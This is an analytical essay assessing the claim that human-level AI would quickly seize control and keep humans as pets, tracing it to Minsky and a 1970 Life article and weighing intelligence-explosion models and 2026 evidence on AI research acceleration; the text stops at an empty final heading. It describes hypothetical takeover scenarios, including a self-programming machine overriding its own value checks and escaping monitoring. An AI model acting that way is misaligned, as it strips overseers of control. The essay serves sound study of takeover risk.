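# Would human-level AI quickly take control and keep the surviving humans as pets?

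## What exactly is being claimed, and where does the claim come from?

The idea that intelligent machines might take control of the world and keep the surviving humans as pets is usually credited to Marvin Minsky (1927–2016), who helped to found artificial intelligence (AI) research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It reached the public on 20 November 1970, when the American weekly Life printed Brad Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a report on a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute in California and on the people trying to build thinking machines. The robot was modest by today's standards, but it could perceive its surroundings, plan how to reach a goal and then act on the plan, a combination that *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) calls revolutionary for its time. The most alarming lines in Darrach's article came from Minsky,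 who was talking about machines that did not yet exist.

### The argument in Life

In Darrach's account, Minsky began by predicting that within three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, tell jokes, get into fights and play office politics. It would then educate itself "with fantastic speed", reaching genius level in a few months, and a few months later its powers would be "incalculable".

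Minsky's colleagues at Project MAC, MIT's computing laboratory, explained to Darrach how this rapid improvement would happen. They said a computer that can program computers would lead fairly soon to one that can design and build a better computer, which could then repeat the step. The mathematician I. J. Good had written of such an "explosion" in 1959. Minsky said, "I'm afraid the spiral could get out of control."

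People could lose control of a supercomputer even if they programmed it to test every important decision for its value to human beings. A machine that writes its own programs could presumably write one that overrode the test, and Darrach stresses that it would need no malice to do so. Monitoring would not help much either, since the larger computers of 1970 were already hard to monitor, and a country that ran on such a machine could hardly unplug it. Minsky concluded, "Once the computers got control, we might never get it back." Humans would then survive only as long as the machines allowed it. He added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

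Being kept as pets is the good outcome in this story. Just before the pets line, Darrach describes the bad one, in which a computer that directs the economy or the nuclear defences comes to rate its own efficiency above its ethical obligation and destroys the social order or mankind itself. Minsky also hedged, saying that people *might* never regain control and that the machines *might* keep them. He and his colleague Seymour Papert held that someone had to solve the control problem before computers took charge of anything essential. The pets line is therefore a warning about what could follow a mistake, not a forecast that people would make it.

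Darrach took the timetable to other AI researchers. Many found it somewhat wishful, and a common reply was "give us 15 years", but he reports that all of them expected such a machine eventually. Many computer scientists outside AI, mostly hardware engineers, dismissed talk of computer autonomy as "cybernetic hoopla". Others doubted that circuits would ever capture the finer workings of the mind, but still expected autonomous computers to change society a great deal.

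Even the cautious answer of fifteen years was on the optimistic side. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Of them, 27% expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that.

### Did Minsky say it?

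Minsky denied at least part of it, according to evidence Muehlhauser collected. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, reports that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal disowning quotations in the article. Another historian, Daniel Crevier, reports that Minsky vehemently denied the three-to-eight-year forecast. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called that quotation "made up" and recalled that he and his fellow pioneer John McCarthy had thought an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser is careful about this recollection because the earliest source he could find for Minsky endorsing McCarthy's range dates from 1981.

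Darrach was not a reliable witness in any case. Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the robot project, complained that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said that his team never demonstrated the robot to Darrach, because the team was changing computers throughout his visit. Yet the article opens with Darrach hurrying down a corridor after the machine. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He claimed it could roam the moon for months without instructions from earth, but by Crevier's account it could barely manage a straight corridor.

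The pets line is harder to settle than the date because Minsky does not mention it in any of the denials that Muehlhauser quotes. The long rebuttal may have addressed it, but in 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy. The line is neither confirmed nor specifically denied, and it comes from a reporter whose other quotations several people disowned, so it is safest to describe it only as "attributed to Minsky."

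The reasoning around the line, that machines would improve themselves rapidly and people might lose control of them, has much better support, because Minsky had published it under his own name four years earlier. Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints the passage. Minsky wrote that once programs have a genuine capacity for self-improvement, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin", and he left open whether people could retain "some sort of control of the machines". He gave no date there and didn't mention months or pets. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The eight-year limit, the climb to genius in a few months and the pets all depend on Darrach.

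Later writers have quoted the remark even more loosely. American Heritage (2001) dates it to 1967 and quotes Minsky as saying, "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets". This version adds a deadline and drops the lucky outcome, in which computers do keep us as pets.

### What the failed date refutes

Minsky's eight years ended in 1978 and his colleagues' fifteen in 1985. Nothing close to the promised machine existed by either date, so the statement in Life was wrong about when it would arrive.

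It also claims that if a machine reaches the general intelligence of an average person, it will pass genius level within months, and people may lose control of it for good. No machine had reached that level by 1978, so this claim was untested, and the error about timing doesn't show that it is false.

The missed date still matters, though. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and McCorduck, which says the first AI researchers had faith that a few great principles lay beneath all intelligent behaviour, and that chess was as good a place as any to isolate them. A person who believes this will expect AI to reach human level quickly and then surpass it quickly. Progress towards human level turned out to be slow, so anyone who still expects progress beyond it to take only months needs a reason other than the old optimism or Minsky's name.

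### Horses, dogs and Labradors

The comparison with domestic animals is more than a century older than the Life article. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the pen name Cellarius. His letter is partly a joke (it ends with a call to destroy every machine on earth), but he also argues that machines develop much as species do, only far faster, and that man will eventually be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". Butler thought people would probably be better off that way than in their "present wild state".

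Butler gave a reason for expecting kindness, which Minsky, as Darrach quotes him, did not. Butler argued that machines need people to breed, feed and mend them, just as people need their livestock, so a machine that harmed its humans would harm itself. He also saw that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce without help. The spiral that worried Minsky starts at about that point, with a computer that designs and builds its successor. Without Butler's reason, humans would be relying on luck, which is the word Minsky used.

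In 1951 Alan Turing, the British mathematician and computing pioneer, took up Butler's theme. He said people should expect the machines "to take control" at some stage, and cited Butler's novel *Erewhon*. *Mocking AI Panic* recounts that Turing thought the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and expected it within the next thousand years if it came at all. He spoke of machines superseding humans, not keeping them. By 1964 the worry had reached the business press. In the Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man*, Burck (1964) listed three common fears, including the idea that computers would push most people into a humiliating, inferior place.

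Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expressed different views at different times. In 1963, according to Muehlhauser, he said a takeover by smarter machines was "a long way in the future", if it ever happened at all. He later told the magazine Omni that he could imagine humans being to robots what dogs are to humans, and added, "I'm rooting for the machines". TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* takes this to imply companionship and mutual respect, but that goes beyond what he said. Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory, had told Darrach something similar in 1970. If people and machines ever came into conflict, Quillian said, "My loyalties go to intelligent life", whatever it was made of.

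The comparison came back in 2015, when Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak spoke of humans as the robots' well-kept family pets and Elon Musk said that people might be like a pet Labrador, if they were lucky. The image's popularity among eminent people shows that it is vivid but adds little evidence that it is accurate, since most of them offered it as a passing remark.

### The terms, and the seven premises

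Writers on the subject now have terms that Minsky lacked. *Human-level AI* can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that an ordinary human can. Minsky's standard was broader because it included greasing a car and having a fight, which take a body as well as a mind. *Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all intellectual work, so a program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify.

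*Takeoff* is the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, and its speed is how long that transition takes. Minsky's figures in *Life* imply that it would take well under two years, perhaps only a few months.

*Misaligned AI* pursues aims its developers did not intend. The computer that overrides its own ethical instructions is an early example. A *takeover* happens when AI systems gain effectively all power over the world against the will of the people they are supposed to serve. A system can be misaligned without taking over, because it may be far too weak to do much about its aims.

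We can use these terms to divide the humans-as-pets scenario into seven premises. If Darrach quoted Minsky correctly, Minsky held some of them much more firmly than others.

1. AI reaches human level. Minsky asserted this outright and put a date on it.
2. It soon goes far beyond human level. He asserted this outright as well, and counted in months.
3. It seeks control. Here he offered only a possibility, and he did not imagine a machine that craves power. In the article the danger is a computer that sets its instructions aside in the course of doing its job.
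4. It gets control quickly. Minsky thought that people might never recover control once they had lost it. He described no sudden seizure, however: the computers of the article already run the economy and the defences because people have put them there. The speed in his account belongs to the machine's learning.
5. Some humans survive. He thought they would, for as long as the machines allowed it, though Darrach sets the destruction of mankind beside this as another possible result.
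6. The survivors are kept. They become a *kept population*, meaning living humans for whom someone else decides food, movement, breeding and numbers. This was Minsky's lucky case, and he went no further than "might".
7. The survivors do not know it. Minsky said nothing of the kind.

The idea that people would be unaware of their position is a later addition to the story. The closest the older texts come is Butler's remark that people who cannot give up their machines are already "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage", which describes people who put up with their position, not people who are ignorant of it. This last premise is about what people could find out, whereas the other six are about what machines will be able to do, what they will aim at and how they will treat people.

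The full claim is true only if all seven premises are true. If each premise had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all seven being true would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%. A low probability would not be reassuring by itself, because the outcome depends on which premise fails. The claim would be false if AI never sought control, in which case people may well stay in charge, but it would also be false if no humans survived.

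## How could a human-level machine become far superhuman within months?

The spiral that Minsky's colleagues described to Darrach in 1970 outlines an answer. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the expectation that this would happen quickly back to Turing, who said in 1951 that thinking machines would not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". Later writers argue about the version in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*.

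Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an *intelligence explosion*, a takeoff that AI drives by improving AI. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Many quotations drop that condition, but the excerpt on Bookmate includes it.

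Good's argument starts from a machine that already outperforms everyone, so it doesn't explain how a machine of average human ability would get that far. It also leaves open how much better each new machine would be, and how long each step would take. If each generation brought half the improvement of the one before, the total would never exceed twice the first improvement, even if the improvements went on forever. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) respond to Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. They argue that it may not if ideas become harder to find or some necessary input runs short.

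### Why software could outpace people

Raising and educating a skilled researcher takes twenty-odd years, but a trained AI system is a file, so a company can run as many copies as its chips allow. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI could run enough copies to do the work of 20 million researchers, allowing for a tenfold error in either direction. They divide the roughly ten trillion tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes) that OpenAI can generate in a day by the 500,000 or so that models each produced when working on research tasks for up to eight hours. The estimate holds only if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's.

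Software can also run faster, on better chips or with more efficient code. At 30 times human speed, a system would do two and a half years of thinking in a month.

But numbers and speed don't fully make up for weaker research ability. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that in the standard economic model of research, enough weak researchers can equal any strong one. The model therefore implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible. Similarly, a million copies of Minsky's average person probably wouldn't do great research.

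The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the most important factor is an AI system's ability to work on its own design. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) contrasts this with human history. People have used the gains from farming, science and computers to make further gains, but they have never been able to use them to give themselves bigger brains, faster neurons or better low-level mental algorithms. An AI system could use its gains to make all of these kinds of improvements to itself, so its growth might be far steeper than humanity's.

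Yudkowsky uses a quantity from nuclear physics to show what such rapid improvement would require. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. The reaction grows if *k* is above one and dies out if it is below. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a few of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same *k* by themselves, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

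The counterpart for AI is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky describes three scenarios. In a "fizzle", returns are so poor that millions of copies of John von Neumann, one of the great mathematicians of the twentieth century, achieve little more than one. In a "combustion", AI speeds up the whole world economy until it doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. In an explosion, one system improves itself so quickly that nobody else's contribution matters. His main evidence for the explosion is that evolution did not need ever longer periods to get from earlier hominids to *Homo sapiens*. That shows that evolution produced large gains in intelligence without diminishing returns, but an engineer working with different materials might get different returns. Yudkowsky had already debated the matter at length in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson, who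 took the sceptical side, and Yudkowsky's paper still presents the size of the returns as an open problem.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, introduced the usual terms in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He expressed a system's rate of improvement as the design effort going into it divided by its resistance to improvement. Once the system does most of the design work, each gain increases the design effort, and progress accelerates unless the resistance grows just as fast. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. Minsky's few months would be a moderate takeoff.

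### A model with numbers in it

Calculating a duration from Bostrom's fraction requires estimates of both its numerator and its denominator. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, is a serious attempt to estimate them.

The model begins on the day an AI company deploys systems that can do all of its AI research. This requires much more than human-level AI, because an ordinary human can't do research at a leading AI company. Davidson and Houlden also assume that for every human researcher there are 30 equally capable AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times as much cognitive labour. Minsky counted his months from a single machine with the mind of an average person, and the model's main version leaves out how long it would take to get from that machine to these systems.

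From that day on, the company's compute, the computing power it uses to train AI, run it and test new ideas for it, stays constant. Only the software improves, including algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. Better software gets more or better thinking out of the same chips, and that thinking goes into AI research that improves the software again. Fixed compute is a cautious assumption, since a real company would keep buying chips. But Forethought also assumes that nobody stops to check whether the new systems are safe, legal or understandable, and such checks would slow progress.

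Four numbers then decide what happens.

The *initial speed-up* is how much faster software improves once the 900-fold labour force starts work. The median guess is eightfold, with a range of 2 to 32. It is far below 900 because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts and have no more compute for experiments than before. The evidence is thin. Five AI researchers' answers implied a speed-up of about tenfold when they were asked for the total, and about 28-fold when they were asked to add up the separate sources of improvement.

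The *returns to research*, written *r*, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It is the closest thing in the model to Yudkowsky's *k*. Because software supplies the labour, each doubling comes sooner than the last if *r* is above 1, and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, progress slows. The median guess for *r* is 1.2, in a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

Another parameter, *p*, measures how much adding researchers in parallel speeds up progress. Its median is 0.3, with a range of 0.15 to 0.6. At the median, doubling the number of researchers speeds it up by only 23%.

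Finally, software progress has a *ceiling*, because no program can produce expert thought on a pocket calculator. Davidson and Houlden compare the compute they expect to need to train such an AI with the smaller amount a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning, and guess how far good engineering could improve on the brain. They put the ceiling 6 to 16 factors of ten above the starting point, which is 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. *r* falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling.

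Together these give a simple rule. Each doubling of software takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. When *r* is exactly 1 the exponent is zero, so every doubling takes the same time.

### Twenty-four doublings

Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months and supplied half of all AI progress, while growing compute supplied the rest. At that pace, 24 doublings would take six years, and because software supplies only half of progress, they would equal three years of overall AI progress. An eightfold speed-up cuts the first doubling from three months to about eleven days.

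With *r* = 1.2 and *p* = 0.3, each doubling takes 96.6% as long as the last. Ignoring the ceiling, all 24 take 6.2 months, and the final one takes about five days. With *r* = 0.7, each takes 9.3% longer than the last, and the total is 30 months. By the end, software is doubling only every 2.9 months, so nearly all of the original speed-up has gone. Changing *p* within the paper's range gives these totals:

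| | *p* = 0.15 | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1.2 | 7.4 months | 6.2 months | 4.5 months |
| *r* = 1 | 9 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| *r* = 0.7 | 16 months | 30 months | 137 months |

Most of the leap comes from the eightfold jump in speed on the first day. With no further acceleration (the middle row), the job takes nine months, and an *r* of 1.2 saves less than three months. The feedback loop mainly determines whether the new pace lasts, so the size of the initial speed-up matters more. The case with *r* = 1.2 and *p* = 0.3 would take 25 months with a twofold initial speed-up and under seven weeks with a 32-fold one.

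Adding the ceiling makes little difference to how long this example takes, which is now between seven and eight months, but on the central guesses it means a burst of progress rather than a runaway. If *r* starts at 1.2 and falls steadily to zero at the ceiling, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance. The median guess puts the ceiling eleven years' worth of progress away, so acceleration stops after less than two years' worth, and progress gradually slows from there.

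Davidson and Houlden repeatedly drew the four numbers at random from their ranges. Three or more years of AI progress fitted into one year in about 60% of the runs, and into four months in about 40%. Ten or more years of progress fitted into one year in about 20% of runs. They think thirty years of progress in one year is out of reach without a radically new kind of AI. Their view is much more cautious than that of Bostrom, who, as Forethought notes, found a transition of days or weeks plausible.

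Three years of progress is roughly the gap between GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs that wandered off the subject, and the first ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden think a jump of that size from systems that already match the best AI researchers would produce AI that is significantly superhuman in many broad domains. The model supports "far superhuman within months" in this sense, and only for the months after AI research is fully automated.

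### Would the researchers run out of experiments?

AI research requires experiments as well as thinking, and experiments use compute. Automation multiplies the thinking but doesn't add chips. According to Forethought, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing in 2025, doubt for this sort of reason that a software explosion would continue past a tenfold gain in algorithmic progress, which Forethought equates to about one year of progress.

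How much the shortage matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*. If it is above one, enough extra labour can make up for missing compute and keep progress going, but if it is below one, adding researchers eventually helps little without more compute. Davidson and Houlden set it at exactly one and give thinking and compute equal weight. A hundred times the thinking with the same compute then counts as ten times the research, so the shortage slows progress considerably but never stops it.

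Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity. They collected figures on staff, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how far the companies shifted from people to chips as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which makes the two easy substitutes. But when they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, which keep growing, the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments. In that case, an explosion would require AI progress to accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly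 implausible.

So the same 27 data points support opposite conclusions and can't settle which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every company in every year. That assumption forces the number of near-frontier experiments to be constant, and they concede that their second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%, which would make research compute about nine times training compute, not a third of it. The error would do no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

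Defenders of a software explosion have several replies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an earlier report by Daniel Eth and Davidson, argues that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because an algorithm that halves the computing power needed for a test also makes the largest models more powerful for the same amount of computing. A test at full scale therefore takes up as large a share of the chips as before.

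The stronger reply is that algorithms kept improving at a steady pace as companies hired more researchers, even though the number of near-frontier experiments did not grow. Forethought notes that growing compute did not allow more of these experiments, because the frontier moved up at the same rate. If the new researchers had been useless, progress should have slowed as the easy ideas ran out. But training compute was also growing, and some new algorithms help only at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once there is too little compute to exploit them. Growth in compute may therefore explain part of the past progress that seems to come from researchers.

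Knowing how well small experiments predict large ones would settle the dispute. Researchers can already extrapolate a long way from small models, and Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve the method. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI would be no better at extrapolating than people are. If it were much better, the bottleneck would ease just as the automated researchers arrived.

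Training also takes time. A large run can last three months or more, long enough for nine doublings in the *r* = 1.2 example. The company couldn't train a new model from scratch quickly enough, so most of the early gains would have to come from refining an existing one. Davidson and Houlden ran a version in which some of the software gains go into shortening the training runs, and their headline percentages barely changed.

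### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most general case against a rapid takeoff in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that the evidence points the other way. Good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. One slow step can hold up an otherwise fast process. Physical limits eventually stop any exponential trend. Enormous growth in computing power has tended to produce much smaller gains in what computers can do. Thorstad thinks Bostrom's defence of the hypothesis does not overcome these objections.

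An explosion could still happen even if ideas get harder to find, because the number of researchers would also be growing. *r* compares these two effects. In most industries the growing difficulty has the larger effect. Cunningham and colleagues note that fields from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort just to keep growing steadily. But an automated AI company, unlike those industries, would produce its own researchers.

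The best available estimates weakly support acceleration. Chan and colleagues, whose co-authors include Davidson and Eth, report central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. The 90% intervals are wide, and two of the three extend well below 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would reach ten times today's pace about a year and a half after full automation, using the average of the central estimates and assuming no other bottleneck.

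That calculation depends heavily on its value of 1.40 for the effect of adding researchers in parallel, which means that doubling the researchers would much more than double the pace of progress. Tadepalli rules out values above 1, as do Whitfill and Wu, because people working side by side duplicate some of each other's work. If we keep Chan and colleagues' average *r* but replace the 1.40 with Forethought's median *p* of 0.3, which also allows for fixed compute, progress takes about six years to reach the tenfold pace. Whether AI progress accelerates at all depends on *r*, but *p*, which gets far less attention, matters just as much to whether it does so within months.

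Tadepalli splits the problem differently. AI can become more *capable*, so that it can do more of the tasks in AI research, or more *efficient*, so that the same chips do more work on the tasks it can already do. An explosion needs both, because efficiency gains alone leave progress limited by the tasks humans must still do, and capability gains alone spread the same chips over more and more tasks. Tadepalli's central estimate of the returns is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, where anything below 1 means no explosion. In the simulations, an explosion occurs 49% of the time, but that figure leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which are also obstacles.

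Thorstad's objections are strong against Good's "unquestionably" and against any claim that intelligence will keep accelerating without limit. They are weaker against the claim that AI will quickly make a few years' worth of progress and then slow down, which already allows for ideas getting harder to find and for physical limits. Still, nobody has shown that *r* is above 1, and anyone who confidently forecasts a takeoff within months is relying on the optimistic half of a very wide range of estimates.

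### How much weight can the percentages bear?

The 60% figure depends on a median *r* that Davidson and Houlden reached by adjusting one empirical estimate five times. The estimate is that training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They double this to 2.8 because more efficient training gives more capable systems as well as cheaper ones. They raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training, then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing. They lower it again to 1.7 because researchers would have no larger machines to explore, and finally to 1.2 because returns should worsen before full automation arrives. Each adjustment has a reason, but several are close to guesses. Without the first one, the result would be 0.6, and progress would slow down from the start.

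The 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump also follows largely from the range Forethought chose. Forethought spreads its uncertainty evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 0.4 and 3.6, and 58% of that range lies above 1, the threshold for acceleration.

Davidson and Houlden acknowledge most of this. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, put little faith in the specific numbers and trust at most one significant figure. They defend a rougher conclusion, that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been, and might be more than ten times as fast. This conclusion also holds in a version of the model where AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation. That seems a fair reading of a model like this, which is good for finding out which assumptions matter but poor at giving odds. Tadepalli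 uses the 49% in a similar way. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. An explosion never happens in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves most slowly, but it happens in 85% of the fifth where efficiency improves fastest.

### Superhuman at what?

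All these models reduce AI ability to one or two numbers, but a superintelligence has to excel at nearly everything. The feedback loop needs only the abilities that improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow abilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. The narrow ones could accelerate while the broad ones lag, especially where a computer can check the results quickly, as in programming and much of mathematics. But Chan and colleagues expect that progress in biology might have to wait for slower and more expensive feedback from the physical world.

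The loop could also stall inside AI research itself. Suppose running a system involves two costly processes, and AI is good at improving only one of them. As the cost of that one approaches zero, the other makes up nearly all of the total, and further improvements to the first hardly matter. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. It would look like the start of an explosion, but it would end unless AI learned to improve the other process too.

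## Does the record up to late 2026 show such a leap?

AI in late 2026 can easily read Shakespeare, one of the things Minsky expected of a machine with average human intelligence. Language models explain the plays line by line and will argue over what a speech means. They also tell jokes on request. Many of the jokes are poor, but Minsky's standard was only what an average person can do.

Office politics is harder to score because it depends on working with the same people for months and guessing what they want. Perhaps the closest skill an AI company has measured is deciding what a team should work on. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) covers the work that OpenAI's researchers hand to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Between January and August, the agents took on more of every kind of research work, but high-level planning remained a minimal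 share of their output.

AI is still well behind people at physical work such as greasing a car. Forecasters mostly exclude such work from their milestones, which cover only "cognitive tasks", white-collar work or mainly non-physical occupations. By Minsky's list, AI in 2026 still falls short of the average person, even though it has done things that no human genius managed.

### Genius came first

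In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Minsky expected a machine to reach average ability first and genius some months later. AI has already reached genius in mathematics, but its judgement in some other kinds of research still looks worse than that of ordinary professionals.

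*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and another human would agree on an estimated 77%. Sarah Wang reran the test that November in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, and found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

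Political science shows a similar split. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the scientific literature as it stood in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched researchers in broad direction but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

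AI seems to do best where a computer can check the answer, as Cunningham and colleagues' argument would suggest. No program can verify that a question is worth a year's work. But some of the gap may come from the tests, because *TASTE* and *IdeaTaste* both reward agreement with human researchers. A model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks where it disagreed with them.

### When would the months start?

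The starting point of Minsky's argument is the day a machine reaches the general intelligence of an average person. If machines gain different abilities years apart, there may be no such day, and the argument needs another starting point.

The leap can't be dated from the first human ability that a machine matched, because computers outdid people at arithmetic long before 1970 and did not become geniuses a few months later. Dating it from the last ability makes the claim more likely to be true but much less surprising. By the time AI can grease a car as well as the average person, it may have been superhuman at mathematics, and probably much else, for years. Little would then separate it from superintelligence, so the remaining progress could well take only months, but most of the rise would have happened earlier and in plain view.

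Forecasters have got round this by starting from AI research, the ability that drives the feedback loop. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, largely abandons the term "artificial general intelligence" in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) in favour of a ladder of milestones. An *automated coder* could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. A *superhuman AI researcher* would make all of its human researchers obsolete. A higher milestone is AI that at least equals the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group places superintelligence above the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

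This deals with the unevenness fairly well, but it weakens the conclusion. A machine that is superhuman at AI research might be mediocre at persuading people or running a power station, and the premises about taking control depend on abilities like those.

### Is AI research already speeding up?

According to OpenAI's September report, the agents ran for fewer total hours than OpenAI's researchers worked before June 2026, but by mid-August they put in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Over the previous six months, people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

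OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. It estimates that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users ran up bills of $23,000 a day.

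A doubled success rate doesn't double the pace of research. If agents did 46% of the work instantly, people would still have to do the other 54%, so research would go about 1.9 times as fast (1/0.54). OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity, because the tasks that agents can't do take up more and more of the researchers' time.

The skill most likely to remove that bottleneck is research taste, meaning the ability to pick good problems, design experiments and learn from the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the experimental part of this skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran them. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. Claude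 Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score, and it cost about a thirtieth as much.

On this measure the best models have doubled their efficiency about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. This acceleration, which looks like the start of an explosion, disappeared when Jaffe and Sherburn scored the same models by the quality of their final results. The doubling time was then 14.6 months throughout. The models need much less computing to reach a given result, but their final results are improving at the old rate. Needing less computing is valuable to a laboratory short of chips, but it isn't clear which kind of progress would drive a takeoff.

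The broadest measurement comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks its staff spent at the company, interviews with about fifteen employees, and internal data on performance, compute and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years' worth of progress in one. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

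The estimate is fragile, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis and dropping to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, which AI does best. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

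### What a doubling implies

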